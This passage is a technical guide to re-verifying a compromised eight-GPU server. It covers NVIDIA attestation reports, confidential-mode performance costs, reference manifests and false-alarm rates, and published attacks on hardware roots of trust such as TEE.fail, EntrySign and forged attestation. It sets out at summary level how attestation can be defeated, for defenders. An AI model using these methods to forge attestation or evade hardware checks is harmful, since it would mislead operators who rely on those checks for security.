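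Intel's combined check fails if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still needs reference values and revocation results from NVIDIA. An operator rebuilding on an isolated network has to let the verifier reach NVIDIA's services without letting the suspect servers reach them.

Even if both reports pass, the intruder could still control the host, the BMC or a network card. Confidential computing treats the host's operating system as hostile, so neither report has to cover it. To check the host, the operator needs the TPM's measurements of its UEFI firmware, bootloader and kernel, plus enforced signatures on kernel modules if the GPU driver runs directly on the host. For parts that produce no measurements, the operator still has to rely on the reflashing described earlier.

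### What a passing report leaves open

A measurement describes the code as it was when the GPU loaded it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset, but their white paper does not explain the mechanism or give test results. Even if the claim is correct, an intruder may not need to change the code. Running firmware also uses pointers, tables and other data, and an attacker who exploits a flaw to corrupt that data can change what unmodified code does.

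Such a flaw could exist in many places in the GSP firmware. Gu and colleagues extracted encodings for 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's software development kit. If malformed input to one of them corrupted the firmware's memory, the hashes recorded at start-up could remain correct. The 2026 GPUBreach attack also worked by corrupting memory on a running GPU. A new report is therefore better evidence from a GPU that was recently reset than from one that has run for weeks.

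The report also covers only selected parts of the GPU's state, because measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would produce far too many values to predict. So a matching report does not mean that every setting in the chip is correct.

Confidential computing mode limits the damage an uncleaned host can do, because it blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers. The register scan by Gu and colleagues made about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 80.25% of them returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values.

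The scan shows that the firewall hides most of what a host could otherwise read, but the remaining 1,042 fields may not be harmless. The program only read the registers, so it did not test which ones a host could change. A zero could mean either a hidden register or an address with nothing behind it. The scan also covered only one GPU model with one VBIOS version, which the operator's own GPUs may not match.

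The host can also interfere with traffic between the driver and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but not the positions in the command queue. An intruder on the host could alter those positions to reorder, repeat or omit commands. The researchers concluded that this might partly undermine the integrity of execution, but they did not demonstrate an attack that changed a model's output.

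The BMC also has less access in this mode. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU blocks any path from the BMC to a customer's data and gives it only basic information about the card's health. This reduces the risk from a BMC that the operator cannot fully check, though such a BMC could still cut the power.

A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded the code NVIDIA released, but outsiders cannot inspect most of that code for flaws because it is closed. NVIDIA also issues the GPUs' certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service, so an intruder inside its signing systems could defeat several of these checks at once. Operators who save the signed reference files for the versions they use can at least detect later changes to those files.

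### The cost of leaving confidential mode on

After the check, the operator can turn the mode off or leave it on to limit what the next intruder could reach. The decision depends partly on speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with the mode on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors.

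| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Language model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs calculate at almost the same speed in both modes, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Sending one piece of work to a GPU took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 microseconds with it on. A language model can need almost 200 of these submissions for each step of its output, so the delays add up. Software can avoid most of them by recording the sequence once and submitting it as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph.

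Asad and Grunseid estimate the added time by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. This estimate matched one of their tests with real serving software but was too low for a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, where it gives about 2.2 milliseconds and they measured 3.7. The added time per submission also rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in the same protected group.

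Training loses more performance because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted NVLink. Encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and better serving software cannot remove that loss.

Loading a model is also slower in confidential mode, which matters when an operator brings a whole cluster back at once. The paper gives host-to-GPU transfer rates of 3.5 GB a second with the mode on and 51.6 GB a second with it off. At those rates, filling a B200 with 180 GB would take 51 seconds instead of about four. Another test in the paper reached about 10 GB a second in confidential mode, so the delay may be shorter.

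These results do not apply directly to the eight H100s, which use an older design without NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the overhead is low, although they also publish the poor results from unmodified software. They did not measure how long it takes to start a confidential virtual machine or check its attestation, and they did not test whether the protection works.

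### Other accelerators

An operator with another manufacturer's accelerators needs to know whether the device signs a report with its own key, which firmware the report covers, and where to get the reference values. The operator cannot determine these things just from knowing that the device has secure boot.

AMD's GPUs, including the Instinct data-centre models, contain a security processor that validates firmware before loading it into other parts of the chip. This signature check helps keep altered firmware out, but it does not give the operator a signed list of what loaded. Before an incident, an owner of Instinct GPUs should ask AMD which models can produce such a list and what it includes.

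Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are mostly available through their makers' clouds, so the provider usually carries out the recovery. Google's Titan chip checks start-up firmware on its servers. Amazon's Trainium servers run on its Nitro system, which includes a security chip that controls writes to the server's firmware. These protections cover the server around the accelerator, so a customer who wants independent proof can ask the provider for a signed report that also covers the accelerator's own firmware.

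Arm's Mali GPUs, common in phones and small computers, have an internal microcontroller that runs firmware without checking it. The host's kernel loads this firmware from an ordinary directory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an earlier attack, MOLE, in which someone with control of the kernel replaced the Mali firmware. The altered firmware could copy protected data at more than 40 MB a second and change the results of AI models. NVIDIA's GSP firmware also comes from a directory on the host, but the FSP checks it before it runs.

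Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, moves the firmware check to Arm's secure monitor, which is more privileged than the kernel. The monitor verifies the manufacturer's signature, rejects old versions, and locks the firmware's memory so that the kernel cannot change it afterwards. Verification took an average of 1.34 milliseconds.

Hasan tested the design only in a software emulation on Google Colab, an online programming service, so the timing and the claim of complete protection still need testing on a real Mali GPU. Hasan's version rule requires the new version to be higher than the last accepted one. Taken literally, this would make the monitor reject the current firmware at the next boot. The rule should also accept an equal version, as the fuse counters described earlier do.

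A Mali GPU without such a check is easier to infect than an H100 but may be easier to clean. Its microcontroller loads firmware from the host's disk at each start, so reinstalling the host from a clean source and cutting the power removes an altered copy. The operator cannot verify from the GPU which firmware it loaded, and has to rely on evidence that the host is clean.

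## Telling a harmless measurement change from tampering

Suppose seven of the eight GPUs in the rebuilt server pass attestation and one fails because a measured hash differs from its reference value. An intruder may have altered that GPU, or a technician may have repaired its memory last year. The hash would change in either case, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which one happened.

*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes the same problem in ordinary servers, where a verifier that compares hashes with an approved list cannot distinguish a malicious change from a software update. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime, an open-source system that uses TPMs to check servers while they run. Unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms, but the researchers also found five vulnerabilities that let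 an attacker avoid detection.

### Why healthy machines fail

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, a GPU's measurements cover its fixed hardware configuration, its VBIOS, the firmware the driver loads, and some of its state during start-up and operation. All of these can change for legitimate reasons.

A driver update changes the measurements because it brings new GPU firmware. A verifier that still uses last month's hashes will reject every updated machine. NVIDIA's verifier avoids this by looking up the reference values for the reported version, but the lookup fails if the vendor has not yet published them. NVIDIA gives this failure its own error message. Operators should not confuse it with a mismatch, because the verifier has not compared any measurements and the failure is no evidence of whether the GPU was tampered with.

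Two boards of the same model can also need different reference values. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* lists identifiers for NVIDIA's reference files. The identifiers for GPU VBIOS files include board numbers and a version, and those for network cards include a part number. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes one measurement on the ConnectX-8 network card as a hash of the server manufacturer's configuration. Cards with identical firmware from two server manufacturers may therefore report different values.

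Some mismatches occur only during an update. NVIDIA expects the two switches in an NVLink switch tray to run the same firmware except for the brief period when an update has reached only one of them. Where a component keeps two copies of its firmware in separate flash chips, the reference values are written for identical copies. An intruder could exploit an exception for mismatched copies by leaving an old, vulnerable version in the second chip, so the operator should finish the update and check again.

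### The HBM3 advisory

Fuse changes are harder to explain because no software update reverses them. The H100's memory, HBM3, consists of stacked chips that the GPU reaches through parallel channels. NVIDIA introduced a repair for certain Hopper GPUs with faulty channels so that customers would not have to return GPUs that could still work. The repair runs during the diagnostics that precede a return. It programs fuses that permanently turn off the faulty channels, and the GPU can then resume normal operation.

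The repair also changes the hardware measurements in the GPU's attestation report. Drivers before r550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so healthy GPUs failed attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA's advisory lists five affected versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. Operators should go by this list because the range in the advisory's title ends at 550.90.12 and omits 550.113. Upgrading to 550.127.05 or later corrects the problem.

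A new driver can correct a hardware measurement, probably because its newer reference files accept the repaired configurations as alternatives. NVIDIA generates reference values as part of each driver build, and the sample file in its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* has a field called "alternatives" for each measurement. The advisory does not explain the fix.

NVIDIA says that failures caused by the repair are not a security vulnerability and suggests that customers cite the advisory when talking to their security teams. But the advisory establishes only that a repair is a possible cause. An intruder who has read it could alter a GPU that runs an old driver and hope that the operator blames the memory. Before accepting that explanation, the operator should look for evidence about the particular GPU:

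- Diagnostic records kept outside the server give the GPU's serial number and the date of the repair.
- Saved attestation reports show that the measurement changed on that date and has not changed since. A value that later returns to normal did not come from a fuse.
- No measurement differs except those that also differ on other repaired GPUs.
- The GPU passes with a clean copy of a newer driver and fails again, in the same way, with a clean copy of the old one.

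The last test takes longer but depends least on records. Passing with the new driver does not rule out tampering, because the upgrade also replaces the firmware that the driver loads and could have removed the intruder's version. If the failure returns with a clean copy of the old driver, the cause must be in the GPU itself. If the GPU also matches the new driver's reference values, a repair is by far the most likely explanation. The operator should run this test on an isolated machine, since the old driver may have known flaws.

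The GPU's error history can help support a channel repair as the explanation. NVIDIA GPUs replace failing rows of memory with spare ones and record each replacement in a small store on the board. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* bases returns for memory faults on a flag that the GPU sets when row replacement fails, for example after 512 replacements. A GPU with no such history would be unlikely to need a channel repair. Both the host and the BMC can read the count, but NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* cautions that it reflects the recorded entries, not the replacements made in hardware. An intruder who controlled the host and BMC could also have reported a false count, so a copy from before the intrusion is better evidence.

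Some Blackwell GPUs can repair their memory without a technician. After two row replacements in the same memory bank, the next uncorrectable error there makes the GPU try to swap the whole channel for a spare. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, the driver then logs error code XID 160, and the swap takes effect after a reboot. The operator should expect log entries for the earlier errors even if there is no service record. NVIDIA's description does not mention attestation, so an operator should not assume that the repair changes the measurements.

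### Version combinations and signed manifests

An operator could combine all of a server's measurements into a single hash and keep a list of approved results. This becomes impractical during updates, when the old and new versions of a component are both legitimate. With n component types and v permitted versions of each, the numbers of approved values are:

whole-server hashes = vⁿ

component reference values = n × v

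If a server has ten component types with two permitted versions each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible whole-server hashes but only 20 component reference values. Permitting a third version of each type raises these counts to 59,049 and 30. Updating GPUs one at a time also increases the number of possible hashes. With two permitted versions, eight GPUs and nine other component types make 17 separate choices, which give 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible hashes but still only 20 reference values. A component may have several measurements per version, but that only multiplies the 20 by a small number.

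Vendors distribute the expected values for components in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). NVIDIA's GPU manifests are XML files with an entry for each numbered measurement, giving its hash and whether it is active. The sample file uses generic names such as "Measurement_0", so when a check fails, the operator may learn only the measurement's number and not which part is affected. NSA's *TCG PC Client RIM* describes a similar format for the host's start-up firmware and boot software, with values from manufacturers, system integrators and resellers.

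The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a newer format for devices with parts from many suppliers. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supplier who knows a component best should ideally provide its values. A CoRIM can contain separate modules, called CoMIDs, for different components. The verifier records who vouched for each value, so it can accept a network card manufacturer's values for the card without letting that manufacturer vouch for the GPU. A separate list can identify the currently active modules, so the verifier does not have to keep accepting an old module just because its signature is valid.

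NVIDIA already publishes CoRIMs for several network devices. A ConnectX-7 file examined on the IETF page contains one module with a version number and four hashes. The format is still changing. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows the sixth draft, while the July 2026 draft by Birkholz and colleagues is the eleventh. NVIDIA tells users to remove the first six bytes of each switch-tray file before opening it with the standard tool. A verifier that cannot read a file should report a missing reference value rather than a tampered device.

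Checking each component separately can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose old GPU firmware relies on the driver to check the length of a message, while new firmware checks it itself, so the new driver no longer does. If the new driver runs with the old firmware, neither checks the length, even though both versions are on the approved list. An intruder could create this combination without altering any code by installing the old firmware, which is still validly signed.

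The verifier therefore needs a rule about combinations as well as a list of values:

a server passes if every component has a permitted value and no forbidden pair is present

Ten component types form 45 pairs, and two versions of each component give 45 × 4 = 180 possible version pairs. The operator has to list only the forbidden ones. Vendors publish some of the necessary information, such as NVIDIA's compatibility matrix of supported GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-mode combinations. For the switch tray, each BMC update package includes an FPGA image, and one manifest covers both, so the operator can require both values to come from the same manifest.

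CoRIM can also express some of these rules. A supplier can make an endorsement conditional on the device's measured state, so a server manufacturer could endorse a combination it has tested. Reference values can also describe an undesired state, such as a version known to be vulnerable.

A verifier that checks only the reports it receives will also miss a component that sends none, so the operator needs a list of the components that must report. In its instructions for the switch tray, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value. This keeps serial numbers from causing false alarms, but a change in an ignored measurement will not make the check fail.

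### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. For illustration, suppose that an operator has 8,000 GPUs, that 0.5% have harmless mismatches, and that an intruder has altered one other GPU. If the check always detects the altered GPU, the operator sees:

8,000 × 0.005 + 1 = 41 alarms

Only one alarm in 41 is real, so staff who investigate the first 20 will probably find no tampering and may begin to dismiss the rest.

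A second signal can help them decide where to look first. Suppose they check whether a repair or update record explains each mismatch, and that an explanation is missing for 90% of altered GPUs but only 5% of harmless mismatches. On average, the unexplained group will contain 40 × 0.05 = 2 harmless cases and 0.9 altered GPUs. The share of real alarms in that group is:

0.9 / (2 + 0.9) ≈ 31%

The chance that an alarm is real rises from one in 41 to almost one in three. There is still a 10% chance that the altered GPU is among the 38 or so other cases, so staff should use the signal to decide which cases to examine first and still examine the rest.

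This calculation assumes that the intruder cannot influence the second signal. If an intruder can add a false repair record, the altered GPU's measurement change will always seem explained, and staff who investigate only unexplained changes will never find it. Repair records in a maintenance system the intruder could not write to are much more useful than logs on the suspect host.

The operator should not apply the fleet's low rate of real alarms to a server that an intruder is known to have controlled. Suppose the operator estimates a 10% chance that the intruder altered one of that server's eight GPUs. At the 0.5% rate, the eight GPUs would have an average of 0.04 harmless mismatches. If one of them shows a mismatch, the chance that the alarm is real is roughly 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.04), or 71%.

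### Choosing which versions to accept

The number of false alarms also depends on the acceptance policy. An exact-match policy accepts only one version of each component. A minimum-version policy accepts any vendor-signed version that is new enough. A third policy accepts any version on the operator's own approved list, which can include two versions of a component during an update.

The last column of the table uses illustrative numbers. It assumes 20 component updates a year, each rolled out gradually. The vendor publishes reference values late for two of these updates, and staff install three others without approval.

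| Policy | What it can let through | Updates a year that stop healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Attacks that leave the measurements unchanged; flaws in the accepted version | 20, because old and new versions coexist during each rollout |
| Any signed version above a minimum | The same attacks; newer versions with undiscovered flaws; untested combinations | 2, when reference values are late |
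| Operator's own approved list | The same attacks; flaws in any listed version; mistakes in the list | 3, when staff install unapproved versions |

The minimum-version policy needs the least work but relies most on the vendor's signing systems. With an approved list, the operator can test a version before approving it, but testing also delays urgent fixes.

An exact match is best for the recovered eight-GPU server, because the operator has just installed every version and so knows what should be there. For the rest of the fleet, an approved list with forbidden pairs is a better compromise. Operators should remove the old version from the list once a rollout ends, to prevent rollbacks.

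An intruder can also target the list of approved measurements, so the operator should build it from signed manifests and keep it on a system that the intruder could not change. Copying the current values from running servers is quicker, but it may approve a value that an intruder has already altered. An exception for a repaired GPU should name that GPU and the exact measurement, and end when the operator installs a driver that recognizes the repair.

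Signed updates still need testing. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* notes that software packages can include scripts that change the system's configuration, so files with valid signatures may still leave a server in an unexpected state. The paper proposes an intermediate repository that prepares packages so a verifier can check the changes they make.

### Investigating one failed report

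NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who find a mismatch to reset the GPU, reload the driver and test again, and to stop using the device if the problem remains. This is sensible in normal operation, but after an intrusion a reset can erase evidence, and passing a later test leaves the first failure unexplained. The operator should save the original report, keep model weights off the server, and start with checks that change nothing.

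1. **Freshness.** Recheck the nonce and the signature. One wrong nonce may result from a delayed message, so request another report. Repeated failures suggest that something between the GPU and the verifier is replaying or altering reports.

2. **Certificate status.** NVIDIA reports the status of the GPU's certificates separately from those of the reference files. If a reference file's certificate has expired, the guide recommends a newer driver or VBIOS, whereas an expired device certificate means replacing the device. NVIDIA also issues a warning for a certificate on hold, which is a suspension that the issuer can lift. The operator should find out the reason before proceeding.

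3. **Version.** Compare the reported driver and VBIOS versions with the ones the operator installed. An older version may mean that the update failed or that an intruder rolled it back. If the version is correct but NVIDIA has no reference file for it, keep the server out of service until the file is available or install a supported version.

4. **Named component.** Find the measurement that failed and compare it with the same measurement on healthy GPUs with the same board model and versions. An older version of NVIDIA's remote verification service returns the numbers of the mismatched measurements, but the lists of results for later versions do not include them. The operator may have to compare the saved report with the reference files directly. NVIDIA's results also show whether the driver and VBIOS files both define an active value for the same measurement, which would point to a fault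 in the reference data.

5. **Repair record.** Look for the evidence of a memory repair described above. A confirmed repair explains only the measurements it affects. If the firmware measurements differ too, continue the investigation.

6. **Reflash and retest.** Copy the GPU's flash for later analysis, then restore its firmware from a clean source, cut mains power and request a new report. If the GPU passes, compare the old copy with the vendor's release. A difference in the code suggests tampering or corruption, so the operator should extend the search to the other suspect machines. If the old code was genuine, the cause may have been a setting or something in working memory.

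7. **Replacement.** If the GPU still fails with supported versions and no confirmed repair, remove it, label it as evidence and ask NVIDIA to investigate. The rest of the server can return to testing with a new GPU, but the old one may have a fault or compromise in the hardware that signs its reports.

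## What to do when the hardware root of trust is itself in doubt

When a GPU fails attestation, the operator knows which device to investigate. But a compromised GPU could still pass if an intruder had extracted its private signing key or could run altered code beneath the checks. To run such code, the intruder could steal the key the vendor uses to sign firmware or exploit a flaw in code that can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory.

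The intruder on the eight-GPU server had administrator rights on the host but, as far as the operator knows, never had physical access to it. Some published attacks need only those rights. Others need someone to work on the hardware with a soldering iron, and the operator can disregard these if nobody could have opened the server.

### Extracted device keys: TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the key behind Intel's attestation reports. The attacker has to control the host's operating system and fit a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) reports that the device cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

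The underlying weakness is that Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so equal data at the same address produces equal ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel accepted this weaker encryption when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

The stolen key certifies the keys that sign reports for TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and for SGX, which protects parts of programs. The researchers could use it to sign a report for any software, including software that ran with no protection. The machine they took it from was fully patched and had Intel's best status, "UpToDate". According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with that status.

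Chuang and colleagues undermined GPU attestation without extracting NVIDIA's keys. This was possible because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to establish that the GPU driver can be trusted. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as if it came from theirs, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application without any hardware protection.

The inventory check described earlier would catch a report borrowed from another GPU, but it would not catch unapproved software that passes on a genuine report from the right GPU. An IETF draft defines a combined result for Microsoft Azure customers, who need to verify that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together. This binding makes it harder to borrow a report, but it gives little protection if an attacker can forge the CPU's part.

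AMD and Intel regard the TEE.fail attack as outside what their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Intel had suggested a memory mode that checks data for changes as a defense against earlier attacks of this kind, but it would probably not stop TEE.fail, which only reads the traffic.

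According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot repair the encryption with an update. They describe a stricter alternative, in which the verifier accepts only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. This suits a company with its own data centre, because it already knows which processors it owns. Without such a list, an attacker could use a key stolen from a vulnerable Intel processor anywhere to sign a report that the company's verifier would accept. If an attacker may have had physical access to a listed processor, the operator should remove it from the list.

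### Flawed checks and stolen signing keys

The intruder on the eight-GPU server already had all the access needed to exploit EntrySign, a vulnerability that Google researchers found in AMD processors. AMD signs updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, and a loader in the processor's ROM checks the signatures. Debian's *CVE-2024-56161* describes how a flaw in that loader could let a local administrator load malicious microcode and compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines.

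Openwall (2025) quotes Google's finding that AMD's signature check used CMAC, which is designed to authenticate messages with a secret key. The design needed a hash function instead. As with Supermicro's BMC flaws, the fault was in the code that checked signatures, and AMD's signing key was never stolen.

Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix by 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*. AMD stressed that an attacker needs local administrator rights and must have developed malicious microcode, as TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports. The second condition became easier to meet in March 2025, when Google published tools for working with AMD microcode.

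Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and notes that a complete fix needs a BIOS upgrade, not just an operating system update. A malicious microcode update disappears when the processor loses power, but altered UEFI firmware can load it again at the next start. The operator should therefore first restore a UEFI version that contains the fix, through a channel the host does not control, and then cut the power. Binarly (2025) warns that attackers could roll microcode back to a vulnerable version, so the verifier should also require a minimum microcode version.

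A later AMD flaw called Fabricked can also be exploited without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious host read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports, and the attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. Operators of servers with AMD processors should find out which firmware fixes the flaw before relying on the processors' attestation reports.

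An attacker who has a vendor's signing key can sign malicious firmware that the hardware will accept, without exploiting a flaw. In 2023, criminals published data stolen from the computer manufacturer MSI, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard on some of its machines. Fuses in those machines hold a hash of the matching public key, so MSI could not replace the key with an update.

Boot ROM flaws can be just as permanent. In 2018, researchers disclosed one in NVIDIA Tegra chips, including the one in the Nintendo Switch. It let anyone with access to the USB port run their own code at start-up, and an ordinary software update could not fix it. No comparable flaw in the H100's boot ROM appears to be public.

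### Recovering by changing the key

If an intruder has copied a signing key but not the chip secret behind it, the operator can often recover without replacing any hardware. The DICE method described earlier makes the key depend on the firmware's hash. A chip can instead make the key depend on the firmware's version number, as AMD does for SEV-SNP reports.

In a simplified version of this method, u is the chip's secret, H is a hash function, and 255 is the highest version number. The ROM code starts with

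s₂₅₅ = H(u)

and works downwards:

sᵥ = H(sᵥ₊₁)

It gives firmware version v the value sᵥ, from which that firmware derives its signing key, and blocks access to u and all higher values until the next reset.

Suppose firmware version 3 has a flaw that lets an intruder copy its secret, s₃. The operator installs version 4, which receives s₄. Because s₃ = H(s₄), the new firmware can compute s₃ and decrypt data saved under it. The intruder would have to reverse the hash to get s₄ from s₃, so they can't use the stolen secret to sign as version 4.

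The vendor then certifies the new key, and the operator sets the verifier to reject anything below version 4. The operator also has to replace any passwords or decryption keys that the verifier released while the old signing key was exposed.

A new key does not help if the intruder has u itself. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor and extracted the secrets from which its signing keys are derived. They could then compute valid keys for any firmware version. The attack needed physical access to a processor, but the attacker could afterwards forge reports without returning to the machine.

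A stolen firmware-signing key also defeats protection that relies only on version numbers. The thief can sign altered firmware and label it version 4, and it will receive the same s₄ as the genuine release. A key that depends on the firmware's hash, as the H100's appears to, avoids this problem.

| What the attacker has | Does patched firmware with a new key help? | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
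| A signing key for one firmware version | Yes, if the chip secret is safe | Patch, then reject the old key and version |
| The chip secret | No | Reject the device and replace it |
| The vendor's firmware-signing key | Only if the device's key depends on the firmware's hash | Compare hashes with saved reference values; wait for the vendor to replace its key |
| A flaw in ROM that exposes the chip secret | No | Replace the chip with one that has a corrected ROM |
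| A physical attack that still works on patched machines | Only until the attacker returns | Control physical access and replace exposed parts |

When a new key is not enough, the vendor can revoke the device's certificate. The GPU still works as before, but it can no longer prove its identity to a verifier that checks for revocation. The operator can also remove the GPU from its own list of accepted devices without waiting for the vendor. The GPU may still be useful for work that involves no secrets.

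A vendor will probably hesitate to revoke a certificate that many devices share. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for a whole GPU model, every GPU of that model would fail attestation, including healthy ones. Operators with large clusters should plan for this, since they might have to choose between running without attestation and stopping work.

### Deleting keys in response to tampering

Some devices erase their keys when they detect a physical attack. Banks use hardware security modules that keep keys in battery-backed memory inside a mesh of fine wires. If someone cuts the mesh, or the temperature or voltage leaves its normal range, a circuit erases the keys. The attacker then has a module that can't prove its identity, and the owner learns that something has happened.

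*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes robust anti-tamper techniques as essential for AI chips to enforce rules against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Fitting them to a GPU server would be difficult. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so any enclosure must let a lot of heat escape. The GPU also keeps its device secret in fuses, which cannot be erased as quickly or cleanly as battery-backed memory.

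A tamper-detecting mesh around only the chip package would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the recording device sat outside the processor. The mesh would have to enclose the memory modules too, which technicians sometimes need to replace. If the mesh triggers key deletion, a false alarm could erase a working GPU's identity. Key deletion also does nothing against an intruder who uses the key through a software flaw without opening the machine.

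### Proving that memory was erased

A verifier can sometimes confirm that a device is clean by relying on a physical limit, such as how much data the device can hold, rather than on a key or other secret stored in the device.

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed proofs of secure erasure for small embedded devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory. It then sends a key, and the device has to return a keyed hash of everything it received. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.

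The device has to receive the key last, because if it had the key from the start, it could hash each piece of data on arrival and then discard it, leaving malware in place. The data has to be random because a device could compress anything predictable. The chance of fitting random data into memory that is s bits too small is at most 2⁻ˢ. An intruder who wanted to keep 1 KB of code would need 8,192 spare bits, so the chance of success would be at most 2⁻⁸¹⁹².

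For one H100 with 80 GB of memory and a PCIe link of about 63 GB a second, sending the data takes at least:

80 / 63 ≈ 1.3 seconds

The eight GPUs could receive their data in parallel if the verifier supplied it fast enough. A separate clean computer would take at least 13 seconds to send 640 GB over a 400-gigabit network, which is short compared with reinstalling the server. The verifier cannot save time by sending a short seed that the GPU expands into random-looking data, because malware could keep the seed and recompute the data when needed.

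An ordinary scrub only produces a message that the work is finished, whereas this proof gives the verifier an answer to check. But filling an H100's main memory would still miss several places:

- Flash memory on the GPU board keeps its contents, and so do the fuses.
- The small processors, such as the Foundation Security Processor, have their own working memory. The GPU System Processor also reserves part of the 80 GB for itself while it runs.
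- The H100's caches, registers and local memory hold more than 100 MB between them, which is ample room for malware.
- Another device can store part of the random data and return it when the GPU needs it.

The last gap is hard to close by measuring time. At its full memory speed of about 3.35 TB a second, an H100 can read 80 GB in 24 milliseconds. If malware frees 1 MB by moving that much random data to the host, fetching it back over PCIe takes about 16 microseconds, which adds less than 0.1% to the reading time. The operator would have to disconnect every device that could hold data for the malware, but the GPU needs at least one connection to receive the random data, so the computer at the other end of that connection has to be clean.

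*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to untrusted GPUs. One of its tests measures how quickly a GPU can hash data, to distinguish data in the GPU's own memory from data it fetches from elsewhere. The tests are designed to estimate how a GPU is being used, and the paper presents their results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They might reveal missing gigabytes but are much less likely to reveal a missing megabyte.

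### Timing a GPU's answer

A verifier can also rely on a GPU's maximum speed. It sends the GPU a program that computes a checksum over its own code, then checks both the answer and how long it took. Malware that alters the program has to do extra work to produce the correct checksum, so its answer should arrive late. Researchers built early versions of this for CPUs and embedded devices in the 2000s.

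Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, adapted the method to NVIDIA's A100. (The first author is at ETH Zürich and is not the Binarly researcher with the same surname.) Their verifier runs close to the GPU, in the protected area of the Intel CPU mentioned earlier (an SGX enclave), so that network delays do not blur the timing. A check works as follows:

1. The verifier copies the checksum program to the GPU and sends an unpredictable challenge for each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors.
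2. The program reads its own code in an order that depends on the challenge and mixes each value into a running checksum. It uses all the multiprocessors and registers, leaving no spare capacity for other code.
3. The program also rewrites some of its own instructions using the current checksum. This is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered copy while computing the checksum over a clean one.
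4. The verifier times the answer and computes the expected checksum itself.
5. If both are right, the verifier and the program agree on a secret key. The program then hashes the job that the operator wants to run, and starts it if the hash is correct.

A fixed challenge would let an attacker prepare the answer in advance. The checksum program also has to be as fast as possible, or an attacker could write a quicker version and use the time saved to run malware. Ivanov and colleagues therefore wrote it in the GPU's own machine code. It ran at 99% of the GPU's peak speed and was about 230% faster than the version from NVIDIA's assembler.

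The untouched program took an average of 0.4941 seconds. The researchers set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above that, or 0.4964 seconds, accepting about one false alarm in 200 runs. They then simulated tampering by adding a single no-op instruction to the 428-instruction loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the lowest time they report was 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

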